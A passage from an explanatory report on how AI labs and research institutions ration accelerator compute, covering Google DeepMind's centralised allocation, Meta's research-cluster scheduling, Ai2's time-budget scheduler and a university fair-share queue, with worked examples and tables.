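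Luan gives several other explanations in the same interview. He describes a research culture at Google in which a few friends wrote a paper together and nobody had the job of moving resources towards ideas that were starting to work. OpenAI, by contrast, picked a few large scientific goals and cared little whether the methods were novel. These differences would have mattered under almost any allocation rule. The market can explain why researchers didn't put together such a run themselves, but it doesn't explain why Google's leaders didn't order one. They could have overruled the market by having more credits issued to Shazeer or by setting chips aside for him.

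DeepMind had the same parent company as Brain but a more top-down structure. Ioannis Antonoglou, a former DeepMind researcher, told Bloomberg that he had ample compute for AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. So DeepMind could concentrate chips on a large project when its leaders believed in it, yet it didn't build GPT-3 first either. According to the Bloomberg article, the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 prompted Google to invest in large language models. Luan is probably right that the market was an obstacle, but it seems at least as important that too few people with the power to act believed in large language models.

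The market also kept any single person from blocking a project. A researcher turned down by one colleague could ask another and, if everyone refused, could still run something small. Under central control, a researcher may have to persuade fewer people, but a refusal from them is usually final. Goldie, who has since co-founded the startup Ricursive Intelligence, said she no longer has to ask "like 10 layers above me for permission".

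### Allocation after the merger

Google announced the merger in April 2023. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet, said that one focused team backed by Google's computing resources would speed up the company's progress (Alba and Love, 2023). Jeff Dean, who became chief scientist, told Fortune (2024) that the merger let Google "pool the compute" and train one large model like Gemini instead of pursuing several fragmented efforts. This is close to the remedy Luan had in mind.

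Dai told Bloomberg that individual researchers still have a pool of compute, but that supply is tight whenever Google is training a large model. When the individual pool is small, even a slight expansion of the main project can take much of it. Suppose a lab has 10,000 accelerators, with 9,000 for its main model and 1,000 for individuals. Moving 500 accelerators, or 5% of the total, to the next version of the main model would halve the individual pool.

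Dai said that in 2024 Google paused some research projects for about three months because of a large training run, and some people abandoned their work. A checkpoint preserves a model's state during such a pause, but the people working on it may well move on. Even if everyone comes back, a three-month pause takes up an eighth of a two-year project's schedule.

According to Dai, researchers who want more compute have adapted, often by choosing short-term questions whose answers might go into the next version of Gemini, because leaders find those requests easier to justify. The allocation rule thus affects which questions researchers ask as well as how soon they get answers. Even if leaders never reject a long-term project, researchers who expect a refusal may not propose one.

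In the summer of 2025, Dai photographed a board game and asked Gemini who was winning. Neither Gemini nor rival models could answer correctly. He thought the problem deserved research but concluded that he would never get enough compute for it at Google, so he left to found Elorian, a startup that works on visual reasoning.

Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, says that some researchers at top AI labs work on language models even though they are more interested in other topics. The carrot, he said, is compute, promotion and a part in the glory of the big training run, and the stick is "that you won't have any accelerators if you don't". McGrath is now chief scientist of Goodfire, a startup that studies the inner workings of AI models. He saw at most the first months of the merged lab before he left, so Dai is the better witness for what happened later.

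Working on Gemini didn't guarantee compute either. Antonoglou helped build it but felt that Google gave too little compute to post-training, in which developers refine a model after its main training. He and a colleague, Misha Laskin, believed that reinforcement learning was the next frontier but weren't sure Google would pursue it. They left in 2024 to found Reflection AI.

Central allocation has given mixed results even for Gemini. Gemini 3 outperformed its rivals in late 2025. By August 2026 Google was behind again, and three DeepMind engineers blamed a failure to prioritize coding, according to Nolan (2026) in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. In October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis published a post headed "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1". Google gave its flagship model priority throughout this period. Concentrating compute lets a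 company attempt a larger project, but the company also loses more if it chooses the wrong one.

Google told Bloomberg that it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for giving compute to its most important priorities, and that it balances the needs of customers and users against long-term investment in research. It didn't say how large the research share is or who decides. Pichai has said that leaders focus on making sure Google DeepMind has what it needs to build cutting-edge models. This is compatible with what the researchers say, because DeepMind can have plenty of compute for Gemini while people working on other things have very little.

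### Competition from cloud customers

Google also rents its TPUs to outside companies, including Anthropic, whose models compete with Gemini. Its search business wants them too. Oren Etzioni, a professor emeritus at the University of Washington, told Bloomberg that "inside Google, every TPU has three suitors," and that a researcher with a "pie-in-the-sky project" is in a tough position against a customer who brings in revenue.

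Google has made very large commitments to outside customers. Anthropic's deal includes five gigawatts of TPU capacity over five years and access to up to a million of Google's seventh-generation chips, according to The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity*. (Data centres are often measured by the electric power they draw.) Anthropic was due to receive one gigawatt in 2026, when Google expected to bring well over one gigawatt of new AI capacity into use. If both figures measure the same kind of capacity, one customer accounts for a large part of that year's growth.

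Demand kept rising through the summer. Google's cloud revenue grew 82% in the second quarter of 2026, and its backlog of contracted work reached $514 billion, according to Pichai's remarks in CRN's *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs, AI Models And Gemini Enterprise*. A few months earlier, he had said Google was short of compute in the near term.

Google can take chips back from a researcher when its priorities change, whereas a customer has a contractual claim on capacity for a set period. Dai made this comparison himself, saying that a startup that pays for a year of compute will get it and that "No one's going to take it away from you."

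It is hard to say how many more chips researchers would have if Google rented out fewer. In the short run the supply is fixed, so a TPU that Anthropic is using isn't available to anyone at Google. But over several years, cloud revenue helps pay for new data centres, some of which Google's own teams will use. Researchers outside the Gemini effort might not get the extra chips anyway. Dai attributes the 2024 pause to a training run rather than to a customer.

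### The departures of 2026

In August 2026, the shortage came up in coverage of people leaving Google. The Next Web's *Google Cloud is booming by selling the AI chips* cites a CNBC report that some Google researchers were frustrated that they couldn't get chips for ambitious projects while Google sold the same chips to outsiders. Pichai replied that securing compute for frontier models was the company's "first priority".

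On August 5 Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind to become its chair. Dean left the same day to found a startup with three senior colleagues. Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, summed up the situation as "DeepMind's long term failure is Google Cloud's short term gain". (GCP is Google's cloud business.)

The evidence that lack of compute drove people out is weaker than that summary suggests. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), five current and former DeepMind employees gave a mix of reasons that did not include compute: large cash offers from rivals, frustration at Google's position in the AI race, low morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. Several of Bloomberg's sources had founded startups, so they are more likely than most to have wanted control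 over their own chips. Even they didn't always leave to get more compute. Google offered Goldie more compute to stay, but she left for a startup that has about the same amount.

That offer also shows that Google's managers could find extra chips for someone they wanted to keep. A researcher whom no rival is trying to hire has less bargaining power, no matter how good their project is.

The evidence is better that DeepMind has less room for open-ended research in general. *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times, says that Google co-founder Sergey Brin urged key AI staff to commit fully to Gemini and that some teams were moving out of DeepMind into Google proper. One engineer told Fortune that Google's usual response to a failing project is "a huge reorg, a reallocation of compute and priorities". If so, long projects can lose their chips because of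 trouble in an unrelated part of the company. A Google spokesperson said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy.

In the year to July 2026, DeepMind also reassigned most of the researchers who wrote the original paper on AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, according to Financial Times reporting that Nolan cites. Some went to Gemini projects, but others went to long-term work on enzyme design, genomics and nuclear fusion. Zeki Data, which analysed DeepMind's hiring for Fortune, found that the lab was gaining ground in machine learning for science. Long-term research can evidently survive at Google DeepMind when leaders choose to support it.

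### What this means for DeepMind's safety teams

The researchers Bloomberg and Fortune quote do not say how much compute DeepMind's safety teams get, and Google gave no figure in its statement. Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on the safety team, resigned in June 2026 over Google's deal to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks, so his resignation is not evidence of a compute shortage.

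The effect on safety research therefore has to be inferred from the general rules. A safety team that tests the next Gemini, or finds a way to make it follow instructions more reliably, is doing work of the kind Dai says leaders find easy to support. A team that wants to train a series of experimental models over two years would need one of those leaders to sponsor it, or would have to use the individual pool and risk another pause like the one in 2024. In Brain's market, the same team could have started small without anyone's approval, though it would have needed many colleagues' credits to train large models.

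## Quotas, preemption and the seven-day limit on Meta's research clusters

Most of what outsiders know about allocation inside OpenAI and Google comes from interviews. Meta has also published measurements. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) analyses 11 months of records from two clusters that Meta's researchers shared, covering 4 million jobs and more than 150 million GPU-hours in 2023 and 2024. RSC-1 had 16,000 GPUs for general AI research, and RSC-2 had 8,000, mainly for computer vision. The findings describe that period, since every GPU was an A100, which NVIDIA introduced in 2020, and Meta has since built much larger clusters.

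### The rules and the jobs

Both clusters ran Slurm, with a GPU quota for each project. A waiting job's priority depended on its project's allocation and on how long it had waited. Once a job had run for two hours, Slurm could preempt it for a higher-priority job. No job could run for more than seven days.

The two-hour minimum protects short experiments, so a 90-minute test is safe from preemption once it starts, even at the lowest priority. The seven-day limit keeps any one job from holding machines indefinitely, but a run that needs more time has to stop, queue again and restart.

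Users submitted about 7,200 jobs a day to RSC-1, where utilization averaged 83%, and about 4,400 to RSC-2, where it averaged 85%. The mix of job sizes was much like ZTE's. More than 90% of jobs fit on a single eight-GPU server, but they used less than a tenth of GPU time. Jobs on 256 or more GPUs used 66% of GPU time on RSC-1 and 52% on RSC-2. Jobs on about 4,000 GPUs were less than 1% of the total but accounted for 12% of GPU use.

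On RSC-1, 60% of jobs finished normally, 24% failed with an error and 10% were preempted. Only 0.6% ran out of time, and some of those probably reached shorter limits their owners had set. The seven-day limit therefore hardly shows in the overall statistics, although it affects every project with a long run.

### Measuring lost time

To measure what interruptions cost a training run, Kokolis and colleagues use the effective training time ratio (ETTR):

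ETTR = R / (R + U + Q)

R is productive running time, U is unproductive running time and Q is time in the queue, each added up over all the jobs in the run. Unproductive time includes repeating work done since the last checkpoint, restarting, and saving checkpoints. A run that trains productively for 90 hours, runs unproductively for 4 and queues for 6 has a ratio of 0.9.

Larger training jobs fail more often because they need all their machines at once, so one broken part stops the whole job. On these clusters, the average time between failures was 47.7 days for a job on 8 GPUs and 7.9 hours for a job on 1,024. Kokolis and colleagues projected 1.8 hours for 16,384 GPUs and about 14 minutes for 131,072.

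For long runs at high priority, where queueing hardly matters, they approximate the ratio as:

ETTR ≈ (1 − N × r × (u + Δ/2)) / (1 + w/Δ)

N is the number of servers, r is the number of failures per server per day, u is the restart time, Δ is the time between checkpoints and w is the time it takes to save one. All times are in days. Δ is halved because a failure comes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints. Saving more often reduces the work repeated after each failure but takes more time.

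RSC-1 had 6.5 failures per thousand server-days. A run on 4,096 GPUs uses 512 servers, so it fails about 3.3 times a day. If saving a checkpoint and restarting take five minutes each, the best interval between checkpoints is about 66 minutes and the formula gives 0.85. Under the same assumptions, a run on 12,000 GPUs gets about 0.74. Raising that to 0.9 would require saving a checkpoint in about ten seconds or cutting the failure rate to about 1 per thousand server-days.

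Actual runs of two days or more on 2,048 to 4,096 GPUs averaged about 0.9, which is good for a congested cluster but covers only the highest-priority jobs. Kokolis and colleagues had no reliable record of when teams saved checkpoints, so they assumed the best interval and five-minute overheads. They give no equivalent figure for low-priority jobs, which wait longer in the queue and can lose their machines to other jobs.

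### A 60-day run in nine jobs

Suppose a run needs 60 days of productive training on 64 GPUs. Eight seven-day jobs provide only 56 days, so the run needs at least nine. The table compares two invented teams. The number of hardware failures follows from RSC-1's failure rate, and the restart times are the two ends of the range that Kokolis and colleagues give. The waits, preemptions and checkpoint intervals are assumptions. In this example, each interruption loses half a checkpoint interval of work, saving takes no noticeable time, and only running time counts toward the seven-day limit.

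| | Well-supported team | Small exploratory team |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at the seven-day limit | 8 | 8 |
| Hardware failures | 3 | 3 |
| Preemptions | 0 | 9 |
| Wait before each start | 1 hour | 12 hours |
| Time for each start-up | 5 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Time between checkpoints | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| Total time in the queue | 12 hours | 252 hours |
| Total start-up time | 1 hour | 7 hours |
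| Total repeated work | 5.5 hours | 60 hours |
| Days from submission to finish | 60.8 | 73.3 |
| ETTR | 0.99 | 0.82 |

The small team finishes twelve and a half days later. Without the seven-day limit, the well-supported team would save about half a day and the small team about five days. A series of such runs that should take two years would take the small team about five months longer.

Almost four-fifths of the small team's lost time is queueing, so a shorter queue would help it more than better software. With the other team's checkpoints and start-up times, the small team's ratio would rise only from 0.82 to 0.85. If it kept its own software but waited one hour instead of twelve, the ratio would rise to 0.94. Checkpoints are still the first requirement, because no run longer than seven days could finish without them.

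A large model team usually has engineers who make checkpoints fast and reliable and write scripts that submit the next job automatically. Meta's clusters put a job back in the queue if a failed health check stopped it, but the program still had to save and reload its own state. A small exploratory team changes its code between experiments and may discover only after an interruption that the new version doesn't resume correctly. It also has fewer people to notice at the weekend that a run has stopped.

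### When a large job restarts

Large jobs on Meta's clusters tended to have high priority, and small jobs had the lowest. When a large job failed because of bad hardware, Slurm put it back in the queue, where its priority allowed it to displace hundreds of small jobs. A researcher could therefore lose hours of work because of a broken server that their own job had never used. One job on 1,024 GPUs failed and went back into the queue 35 times, causing 548 preemptions that affected more than 7,000 GPUs.

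Kokolis and colleagues estimate that such preemptions caused 16% of the computing lost to hardware failures on RSC-1, but the true share may well be higher. They assumed that every job saved a checkpoint hourly and so lost half an hour of work on average. Hourly saving was typical of the larger jobs, however, and the preempted jobs were much smaller. Under the two-hour rule, a preempted job without a checkpoint lost at least two hours of work, four times the assumed amount. If none of the preempted jobs had checkpoints, their share of the loss would be at least 43%. The estimate also leaves out GPUs that sit idle because they are too scattered for the next job to use.

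Operators can prevent some of this damage without changing anyone's priority. Meta found 40 servers that repeatedly caused jobs to fail even though they passed the ordinary health checks. The 24 on RSC-1 made up 1.2% of the cluster but affected 13% of daily jobs. After Meta began detecting and removing such servers, the failure rate of jobs on 512 GPUs or more fell from 14% to 4%.

### Meta's global scheduler

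Slurm managed the research clusters, but Meta also trains models in tens of data-centre regions around the world. Users used to choose a region by hand, store their training data there and queue for its GPUs. Moving the data later was slow, so one region could have a long queue while another had idle machines. In the worst region, demand from high-priority jobs was 2.63 times the supply of GPUs.

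*MAST* (Choudhury, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the global scheduler that Meta built to fix this. Its software copies training data to several regions in advance. When a job reaches the front of the global queue, each region with the right data and machines calculates how it would place the job, and the scheduler picks the best plan. Balancing data and jobs this way reduced the worst region's ratio to 0.98, and the scheduler kept an average of 98% of GPU time allocated. The extra copies increased storage by 75% to 125%, which Choudhury and colleagues consider worthwhile because GPUs are so expensive.

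The 0.98 covers only high-priority work. Total demand still exceeded supply, and Meta filled the gaps with low-priority experiments that the scheduler could stop at any time. Managers set each team's quota and priority by hand, according to business priorities. Jobs within the quota get the team's priority, and their waits were consistently short. Jobs beyond it drop to the lowest priority, where waits were sometimes erratic. The scheduler preempted each workload once on average, but it might stop a low-priority workload several times and never interrupt a high-priority one.

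The global scheduler uses waiting time and light recent use only to rank jobs of equal priority. A research team with low business priority can't overtake a product team by waiting longer, as it sometimes could under Slurm's weighted sum. When the global scheduler has to stop a job, it starts with the longest-running job at the lowest priority level. This disadvantages long experiments, but the scheduler saves a checkpoint before stopping them, so they lose much less work than a job that Slurm interrupts between checkpoints.

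### Fundamental research and the model teams

Meta founded its Fundamental AI Research lab (FAIR) in 2013 for open-ended research, and FAIR had the least obvious claim to business priority of any group at the company. Much of its work had the same difficulty competing for compute that long-horizon safety research has, though FAIR is not a safety lab.

The first well-known fight over compute was at FAIR. In 2022 a mostly US-based team released a large language model called OPT-175B, while a team in Paris began work on the smaller Llama. The two teams clashed over computing resources, according to Maginative's summary of reporting by The Information, *Meta AI's Internal Struggle Over Resources and Talent Retention*. Llama was a great success and Meta abandoned OPT-175B, but by then many of Llama's creators had left. Two of them later founded the French AI company Mistral, as Goldman (2025)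 reports in *Meta’s AI research lab is ‘dying a slow death,’ some insiders say*.

After Llama 2, Meta gave the Llama models to a separate product group, GenAI. It also built two new clusters for generative AI because, according to Meta (2024), its research clusters had older hardware and were not closely integrated with its production systems. The new clusters had 24,000 GPUs each, giving them twice as many in total as RSC-1 and RSC-2 combined. Meta trained Llama 3 on both new clusters.

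By April 2025, former employees had told Goldman that FAIR got less computing power than the generative AI teams. Meta said it does not comment on compute allocation. Yann LeCun, who founded FAIR and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that having GenAI freed FAIR to return to long-term research. Both accounts can be true, since a lab can be free of product work and still lack GPUs. Some of the seven former employees had left in 2021 or 2023 and may not have known the current split first-hand. One would also expect a lab that no longer trained the largest models to get a smaller share, and the smaller share doesn't show how many good projects went without compute.

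Meta reorganized its AI teams several more times that year. In May it split most of them between a products group and a group for Llama and other core models, and left FAIR separate, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025). In October it cut about 600 jobs across FAIR, product AI and AI infrastructure, but spared its newer TBD Lab and kept hiring for it, according to Axios' *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations* (2025). Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in a memo that smaller teams would need fewer conversations to reach a decision.

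FAIR and the product teams had often competed for computing resources before the cuts, according to unnamed sources in CNBC reporting relayed by TechRepublic's *Meta Cuts 600 Jobs in AI Division to Streamline Operations*. A few weeks later, Tian Yuandong, a former research director at FAIR, said publicly that limited computing resources had caused conflicts inside the company as large language models became a major focus of AI development, according to The Star's *Meta Platforms’ AI lay-offs triggered by resource competition, says ex-researcher* (2025). None of these reports gives FAIR's share of the compute.

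Meta's capacity is now much larger. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes a gigawatt-scale cluster whose first phase supports Muse, Meta's current family of models. A larger fleet doesn't guarantee more GPUs for fundamental research, since other uses can grow with it. *Anthropic is in early talks to lease $10 billion in compute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Meta was building a cloud business and was in early talks to lease that amount of compute to Anthropic. If Meta rents out capacity on that scale, its researchers will compete with paying customers for compute, as Google's do.

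Leaders sometimes commit compute despite uncertain results. In an interview for Cheeky Pint's *Muse Wonder* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, recalled deciding at the end of 2025 to spend $100 billion or $200 billion on AI when "we haven't seen the models yet". He accepted that risk for models central to Meta's product plans, and a fundamental research team can seldom argue that its own work is central to such plans.

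## The Allen Institute for AI's replacement of priorities with time budgets

Managers at Meta set each team's priority, but researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, could give their own jobs high priority without penalty. Eventually every job that ran had high priority. Ai2's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, published in October 2026, explains why the institute dropped priorities and how it now divides GPU time by budget.

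Ai2 has thousands of NVIDIA GPUs, in clusters of 88 to 1,024. About 150 researchers use them to train language and vision models, simulate robots and adapt models for scientific work. At any moment, the jobs they have submitted require two to three times as many GPUs as Ai2 has. The shortage itself may create some of this demand, since people who expect a long wait have reason to submit jobs early.

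### How the old scheduler failed

Under the old rules, researchers could choose to protect a job from preemption. Each team had a limit on how many GPUs its protected jobs could hold at once. Unprotected jobs could use idle GPUs beyond that limit, but the scheduler could stop them.

These rules worked badly for debugging. A researcher fixing a broken program runs it for a few minutes, reads the error, changes a line and runs it again, which is impractical if every run has to wait in a long queue. Some researchers therefore started jobs that did nothing and left them running so they could connect to the GPUs whenever they needed to, a practice Ai2 calls squatting. Each idle job kept GPUs from everyone else and lengthened the queue, which gave other researchers more reason to do the same.

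Priorities lost their meaning in much the same way. Once some people gave routine work high priority, jobs left at lower levels had to wait behind it. People could raise a job's priority without giving anything up, so they did. Eventually, 100% of the jobs that ran had high priority.

Protection from preemption also slowed repairs. Before stopping a protected job on a machine with a known fault, engineers had to find the job's owner and agree on a time to shut it down. On-call engineers spent most of their ticket response time on these negotiations.

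### Why exclusive machines sat idle

Ai2 admits it was slow to see the cause of these problems. It first tightened control over how people set priorities, then worked around the scheduler by giving important projects their own GPUs.

That protected those projects but wasted machines, because a research team's need for GPUs varies. A team may spend weeks preparing data or studying results, and then need as many GPUs as it can get. During those weeks, its GPUs sat idle while another team with jobs ready to run had to wait. Managers could not have solved this with a better timetable, because they would have needed to know when each team would be ready, which depends on the results of experiments nobody has run yet.

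Runway, which makes AI video models, also concluded that fixed partitions waste GPUs and chose Kueue so that teams could borrow each other's idle reservations, according to its *No Idle GPUs*. Lending keeps the GPUs busy, but by itself it doesn't credit a team for the weeks its GPUs were on loan.

### Budgets of GPU time

Teams at Ai2 still own compute, but managers now give each project a percentage of GPU time instead of a set of GPUs. Leaders divide the total among programs, and each manager divides a program's share among projects and researchers.

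A project's share of total capacity is its own percentage multiplied by the percentages of the levels above it. In Ai2's example, given in PyTorchKR's *Ai2의 GPU 인프라 개선 사례* (2026), a Korean summary of the post, Program A gets 70% of capacity and Project A1 gets 50% of that. Project A1 is therefore entitled to 35% of the total (0.7 × 0.5), however many projects are queueing elsewhere. On a cluster of 1,000 GPUs, that is 252,000 GPU-hours in 30 days. The project could use 350 GPUs all month, or wait for two weeks and then use 700.

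The scheduler applies fair-share down this hierarchy, so jobs from the projects furthest below their share go first. The method is old, and Ai2's contribution is mainly to apply it to a tree that follows the institute's structure, with percentages that managers settle before the jobs exist. Ai2 argues that leaders can debate in advance which research matters most, even though nobody can forecast demand for GPUs precisely. It wants them to "think like investors" and allocate GPU time to each effort according to its likely impact.

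A job is now protected from preemption only if a time budget covers it. A team can still hold GPUs with an idle job, but doing so wastes its own GPU time.

Under what Ai2 calls a time-slicing contract, a running job is protected for a minimum period, after which the scheduler may give its machines to someone with a better claim. Short experiments may be unaffected. Figures in *Introducing Ai2's Beaker* (Guerquin, 2022) give an average of about three hours per experiment over a year of work on Beaker, Ai2's computing platform. A training run of several weeks spans many such periods, so it needs reliable checkpoints even when its budget covers the whole run.

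### Waiting and catching up

Suppose two teams share 100 GPUs and each has a budget of half the GPU time. Team B always has more work than it can run. Team A spends four weeks preparing an experiment without using any GPUs, then has enough work to fill the entire cluster for the next four weeks.

The table compares three rules over the eight weeks, in GPU-weeks (one GPU in use for one week). In the last two columns, each team can use the other's idle time.

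| | 50 exclusive GPUs each | Shared budget, reset after week 4 | Shared budget, carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A, weeks 1–4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Team A, weeks 5–8 | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Team B, weeks 1–4 | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| Team B, weeks 5–8 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Idle | 200 | 0 | 0 |

With exclusive machines, Team A's 50 GPUs sit idle during the month it spends preparing, and it never gets that time back. If unused budget carries over, Team B uses the whole cluster while Team A prepares, and then Team A uses the whole cluster until both have used the same amount. Team A gets twice as much computing as it would with exclusive machines, and Team B gets the same amount, only earlier.

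If Ai2 reset the accounts after week 4, the cluster would be just as busy, but Team A would get no more time than it did with exclusive machines. Only Team B would benefit from the time Team A had left unused. A time budget therefore suits uneven work only to the extent that unused time carries over.

The drawback of unlimited carry-over is that one team can shut out another for a long time. In the example, Team B runs nothing for a month, and if Team A had waited a year, it could shut Team B out for a year. An operator therefore has good reason to set some limit. NVIDIA's Run:ai and KAI schedulers offer a related rule, time-based fairshare, which gives a boost to teams that have been waiting and evens out computing time over days and weeks. The rule applies only to the pool left over after guaranteed quotas, and NVIDIA suggests planning around weekly or monthly budgets.

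A monthly budget period can be too short for a small project that needs large runs. A team with 2% of a 1,000-GPU cluster would get 14,400 GPU-hours in 30 days. A ten-day run on 500 GPUs needs 120,000 GPU-hours, more than eight months of the team's budget. If the accounts reset every month, the team can never save enough, and each month's budget covers only about 29 hours of the run. The team could instead train on 20 GPUs for 250 days, if the model fits on them and the team can wait that long for the result.

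### What users know about their own jobs

Ai2 describes its old cluster as a tragedy of the commons, in which people who each try to get the most from a shared resource end up abusing it. The underlying problem is that researchers usually know better than the institute how valuable their jobs are, but they gain by overstating that value or by holding on to machines they don't currently need.

Trying to measure need can make things worse. Ai2 repeats an anecdote from the 2011 paper by Ghodsi and colleagues that introduced Dominant Resource Fairness, a rule for sharing several kinds of resource at once. A search company gave dedicated machines to users who could guarantee to keep them busy. Users responded by adding infinite loops to their code, which kept the processors running without doing useful work.

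Dominant Resource Fairness removes one reason for users to exaggerate. The scheduler identifies each user's main resource, the one they take the largest fraction of, and tries to make those fractions equal across users. Suppose a cluster has 90 GPUs and 900 processor cores. A vision team's jobs need 1 GPU and 4 cores each, so its main resource is GPUs. A robotics team runs simulations that need 1 GPU and 20 cores each, so its main resource is cores. The rule gives the vision team 60 jobs and the robotics team 30. The vision team has 60 of the 90 GPUs and the robotics team has 600 of the 900 cores, two-thirds in each case.

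If the vision team pretends that each of its jobs needs 20 cores, its jobs look as demanding as the robotics team's, the cores run out sooner, and each team gets only 22 jobs. The vision team runs 38 fewer jobs than if it had told the truth. Ghodsi and colleagues proved that under their rule no user can gain by misstating what their jobs need. NVIDIA's KAI scheduler still applies this rule across queues, according to Saturn Cloud's *KAI Scheduler*.

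The proof covers what a job needs but not what it is worth. An operator can give some users more weight than others, but someone still has to choose the weights. The basic rule also depends only on current use, so a team that has waited for a month gets no credit. Ai2's budgets address both problems by having managers choose the weights and by comparing use with shares over time.

Project leaders can no longer gain GPU time by relabelling jobs, but they can still exaggerate the likely impact of their work when managers set the percentages. This is probably an improvement, because managers can examine a few dozen claims more carefully than thousands of job labels, and a larger percentage for one project visibly means a smaller one for another. Researchers who share a project's budget may still compete for it by relabelling jobs, though their manager is close enough to notice.

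### Results of a 30-day trial

Over 30 days, teams received 98% of the GPU time they were owed, according to PyTorchKR's account of the post. The worst-served of 15 allocations received 90%, a rate at which a month's worth of compute takes about 33 days. The scheduler mostly delivered what managers had promised, but researchers still got much less compute than they requested, because requests are two to three times the supply.

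Debugging improved most, with 90% of jobs starting within 30 seconds, compared with two hours under the old scheduler. People should therefore have much less reason to leave idle jobs running. Repairs that required manual intervention fell by 74%, because the new scheduler automatically removes jobs from faulty machines once their guaranteed time ends.

Occupancy, the fraction of available GPU time that the scheduler has assigned to some job, was 98% both before and after the change. A job that holds GPUs without using them counts the same as a training run, so occupancy can be 98% even while researchers are hoarding part of the cluster. Ai2 tracks three other measures: availability (how often the hardware is working), impact (how often the most valuable jobs get resources) and utilization (how much of a GPU's capacity a job uses). It designed the new scheduler to raise impact, which is also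 the hardest of the four to measure because someone must judge which jobs are valuable.

Some work got harder. Interactive sessions, in which a researcher works directly on a machine, are now protected for at most eight hours. Large jobs wait longer because free GPUs are scattered in small groups, a problem called fragmentation that Ai2 is still investigating.

Guaranteed periods may lengthen the wait for large jobs. In a hypothetical cluster of 64 servers, each is running a job whose eight-hour guarantee began at a random time. If the scheduler collects servers as their guarantees expire, a job that needs k of them waits 8 × k/65 hours on average. That is about 7 minutes for one server, nearly 4 hours for half the cluster and almost 8 hours for all of it. The servers collected early sit idle unless the scheduler fills them with jobs it can stop at any moment. A few hours matter little to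 a run that lasts weeks, but they add up if the run often loses its machines and has to collect them again.

The trial compares one institute before and after the change, so a shift in what researchers were working on could explain part of the improvement. The fall from two hours to 30 seconds is too large for that to be the main reason. But thirty days is too short to show what happens to a project that waits half a year for its one large run, or to one whose managers change their minds.

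### What leaders choose to fund

A budget greatly helps a team whose research has no product, because the team doesn't have to win an argument over every job. Other teams can't take its share by calling their own work urgent. If its unused time carries over, the team can also spend months building an experiment without keeping idle jobs running to hold its place.

All of this depends on a project having a budget. A project without one can run only unprotected jobs in the gaps left by projects with budgets, and those gaps are few at 98% occupancy with a long queue. The scheduler enforces whatever budgets leaders set. Leaders who think like investors might back a two-year safety project because they expect a large payoff, or they might prefer a project that will have results to show by the next budget round.

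A budget hierarchy like this would have made the disputed allocations at OpenAI and Google explicit. OpenAI's Superalignment team never learned how to calculate its promised 20%, but under this system it could have compared its assigned percentage with the GPU time it received. When Google paused research projects for a large training run, managers would have had to cut those projects' percentages openly. But the software would only have enforced the shares that leaders chose, and OpenAI's leaders could have given the team 2% from the start.

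Ai2 also has an easier problem than those companies, because these clusters serve its own researchers and no paying customers. Suppose a company gives 70% of its compute to products and 30% to research, and a safety project gets a tenth of the research share, or 3% of the total. If executives then raise the product share to 85%, the project drops to 1.5% of the total, even though it still gets a tenth of the research share.

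## University clusters and fair-share queues

Like Ai2's cluster, university clusters have no paying customers. But universities seldom have a manager who can rank one professor's research above another's, so their clusters tend to rely on a fair-share formula and limits on how long each job can run.

The University of Chicago's Data Science Institute (DSI) had 140 GPUs in its cluster in September 2025, including 16 H100s and 20 of the newer H200s, according to its *Current Cluster Information*. The server room's power supply is the main limit on the cluster's growth. DSI reserves some machines for particular grants. Students can use the cluster with written approval from a DSI faculty mentor, according to DSI's *Getting Access*. DSI bans commercial work on the cluster.

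### Three tiers of service

Every job runs in one of three tiers, which UChicago DSI's *Job Scheduling & Priority Policy* sets out:

| | General | Protected | Interactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-share cost of one GPU-hour | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Longest job | 12 hours | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| Jobs running at once, per user | 24 | 1 | 1 |
| Can preempt | Nothing | Nothing | General jobs |
| Preemptable by | Interactive jobs | Nothing | Nothing |

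The fair-share cost is how heavily the scheduler counts an hour of use against a user's later jobs. A four-hour interactive session on four GPUs lowers a user's standing as much as 32 hours of ordinary training on the same GPUs. At Ai2, researchers could raise a job's priority with no penalty, and eventually they all did. At Chicago, researchers who do so move back in the queue for later jobs, so nobody has to judge whose work is urgent.

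### A month-long training job

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) measures how fast academic hardware can train well-known models. It reports that a language model with 2.8 billion parameters takes about 31 days to train on four H100s.

The protected tier would require 372 two-hour jobs at four times the cost, so the student uses the general tier, where the run takes 62 jobs of 12 hours. DSI lets each user have 200 jobs in the system, so the student can submit all 62 at once and tell Slurm to hold each one until the previous one ends. Each job resumes from the last checkpoint. If every job waits two hours in the queue, the run takes 36 days. If every job waits 12 hours, it takes 62 days.

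A colleague who opens an interactive session can displace the student's training job. Slurm sends a warning, waits five minutes, stops the job and puts it back in the queue. A program that saves a checkpoint when the warning arrives loses little work. Other people's training jobs can't displace the student's, no matter how high they rank.

Meanwhile the group's priority falls. DSI halves the weight of past use every two days but doesn't state its exact formula, so the table uses Slurm's classic one. These figures assume that the group has a 2% share of a pool of 100 busy GPUs, that nobody else in the group is running jobs, and that the student's jobs run without a break.

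| Time | Group's share of recent use | Fair-share factor |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0% | 1 |
| Day 2 | 2% | 0.50 |
| Day 4 | 3% | 0.35 |
| Day 8 | 3.75% | 0.27 |
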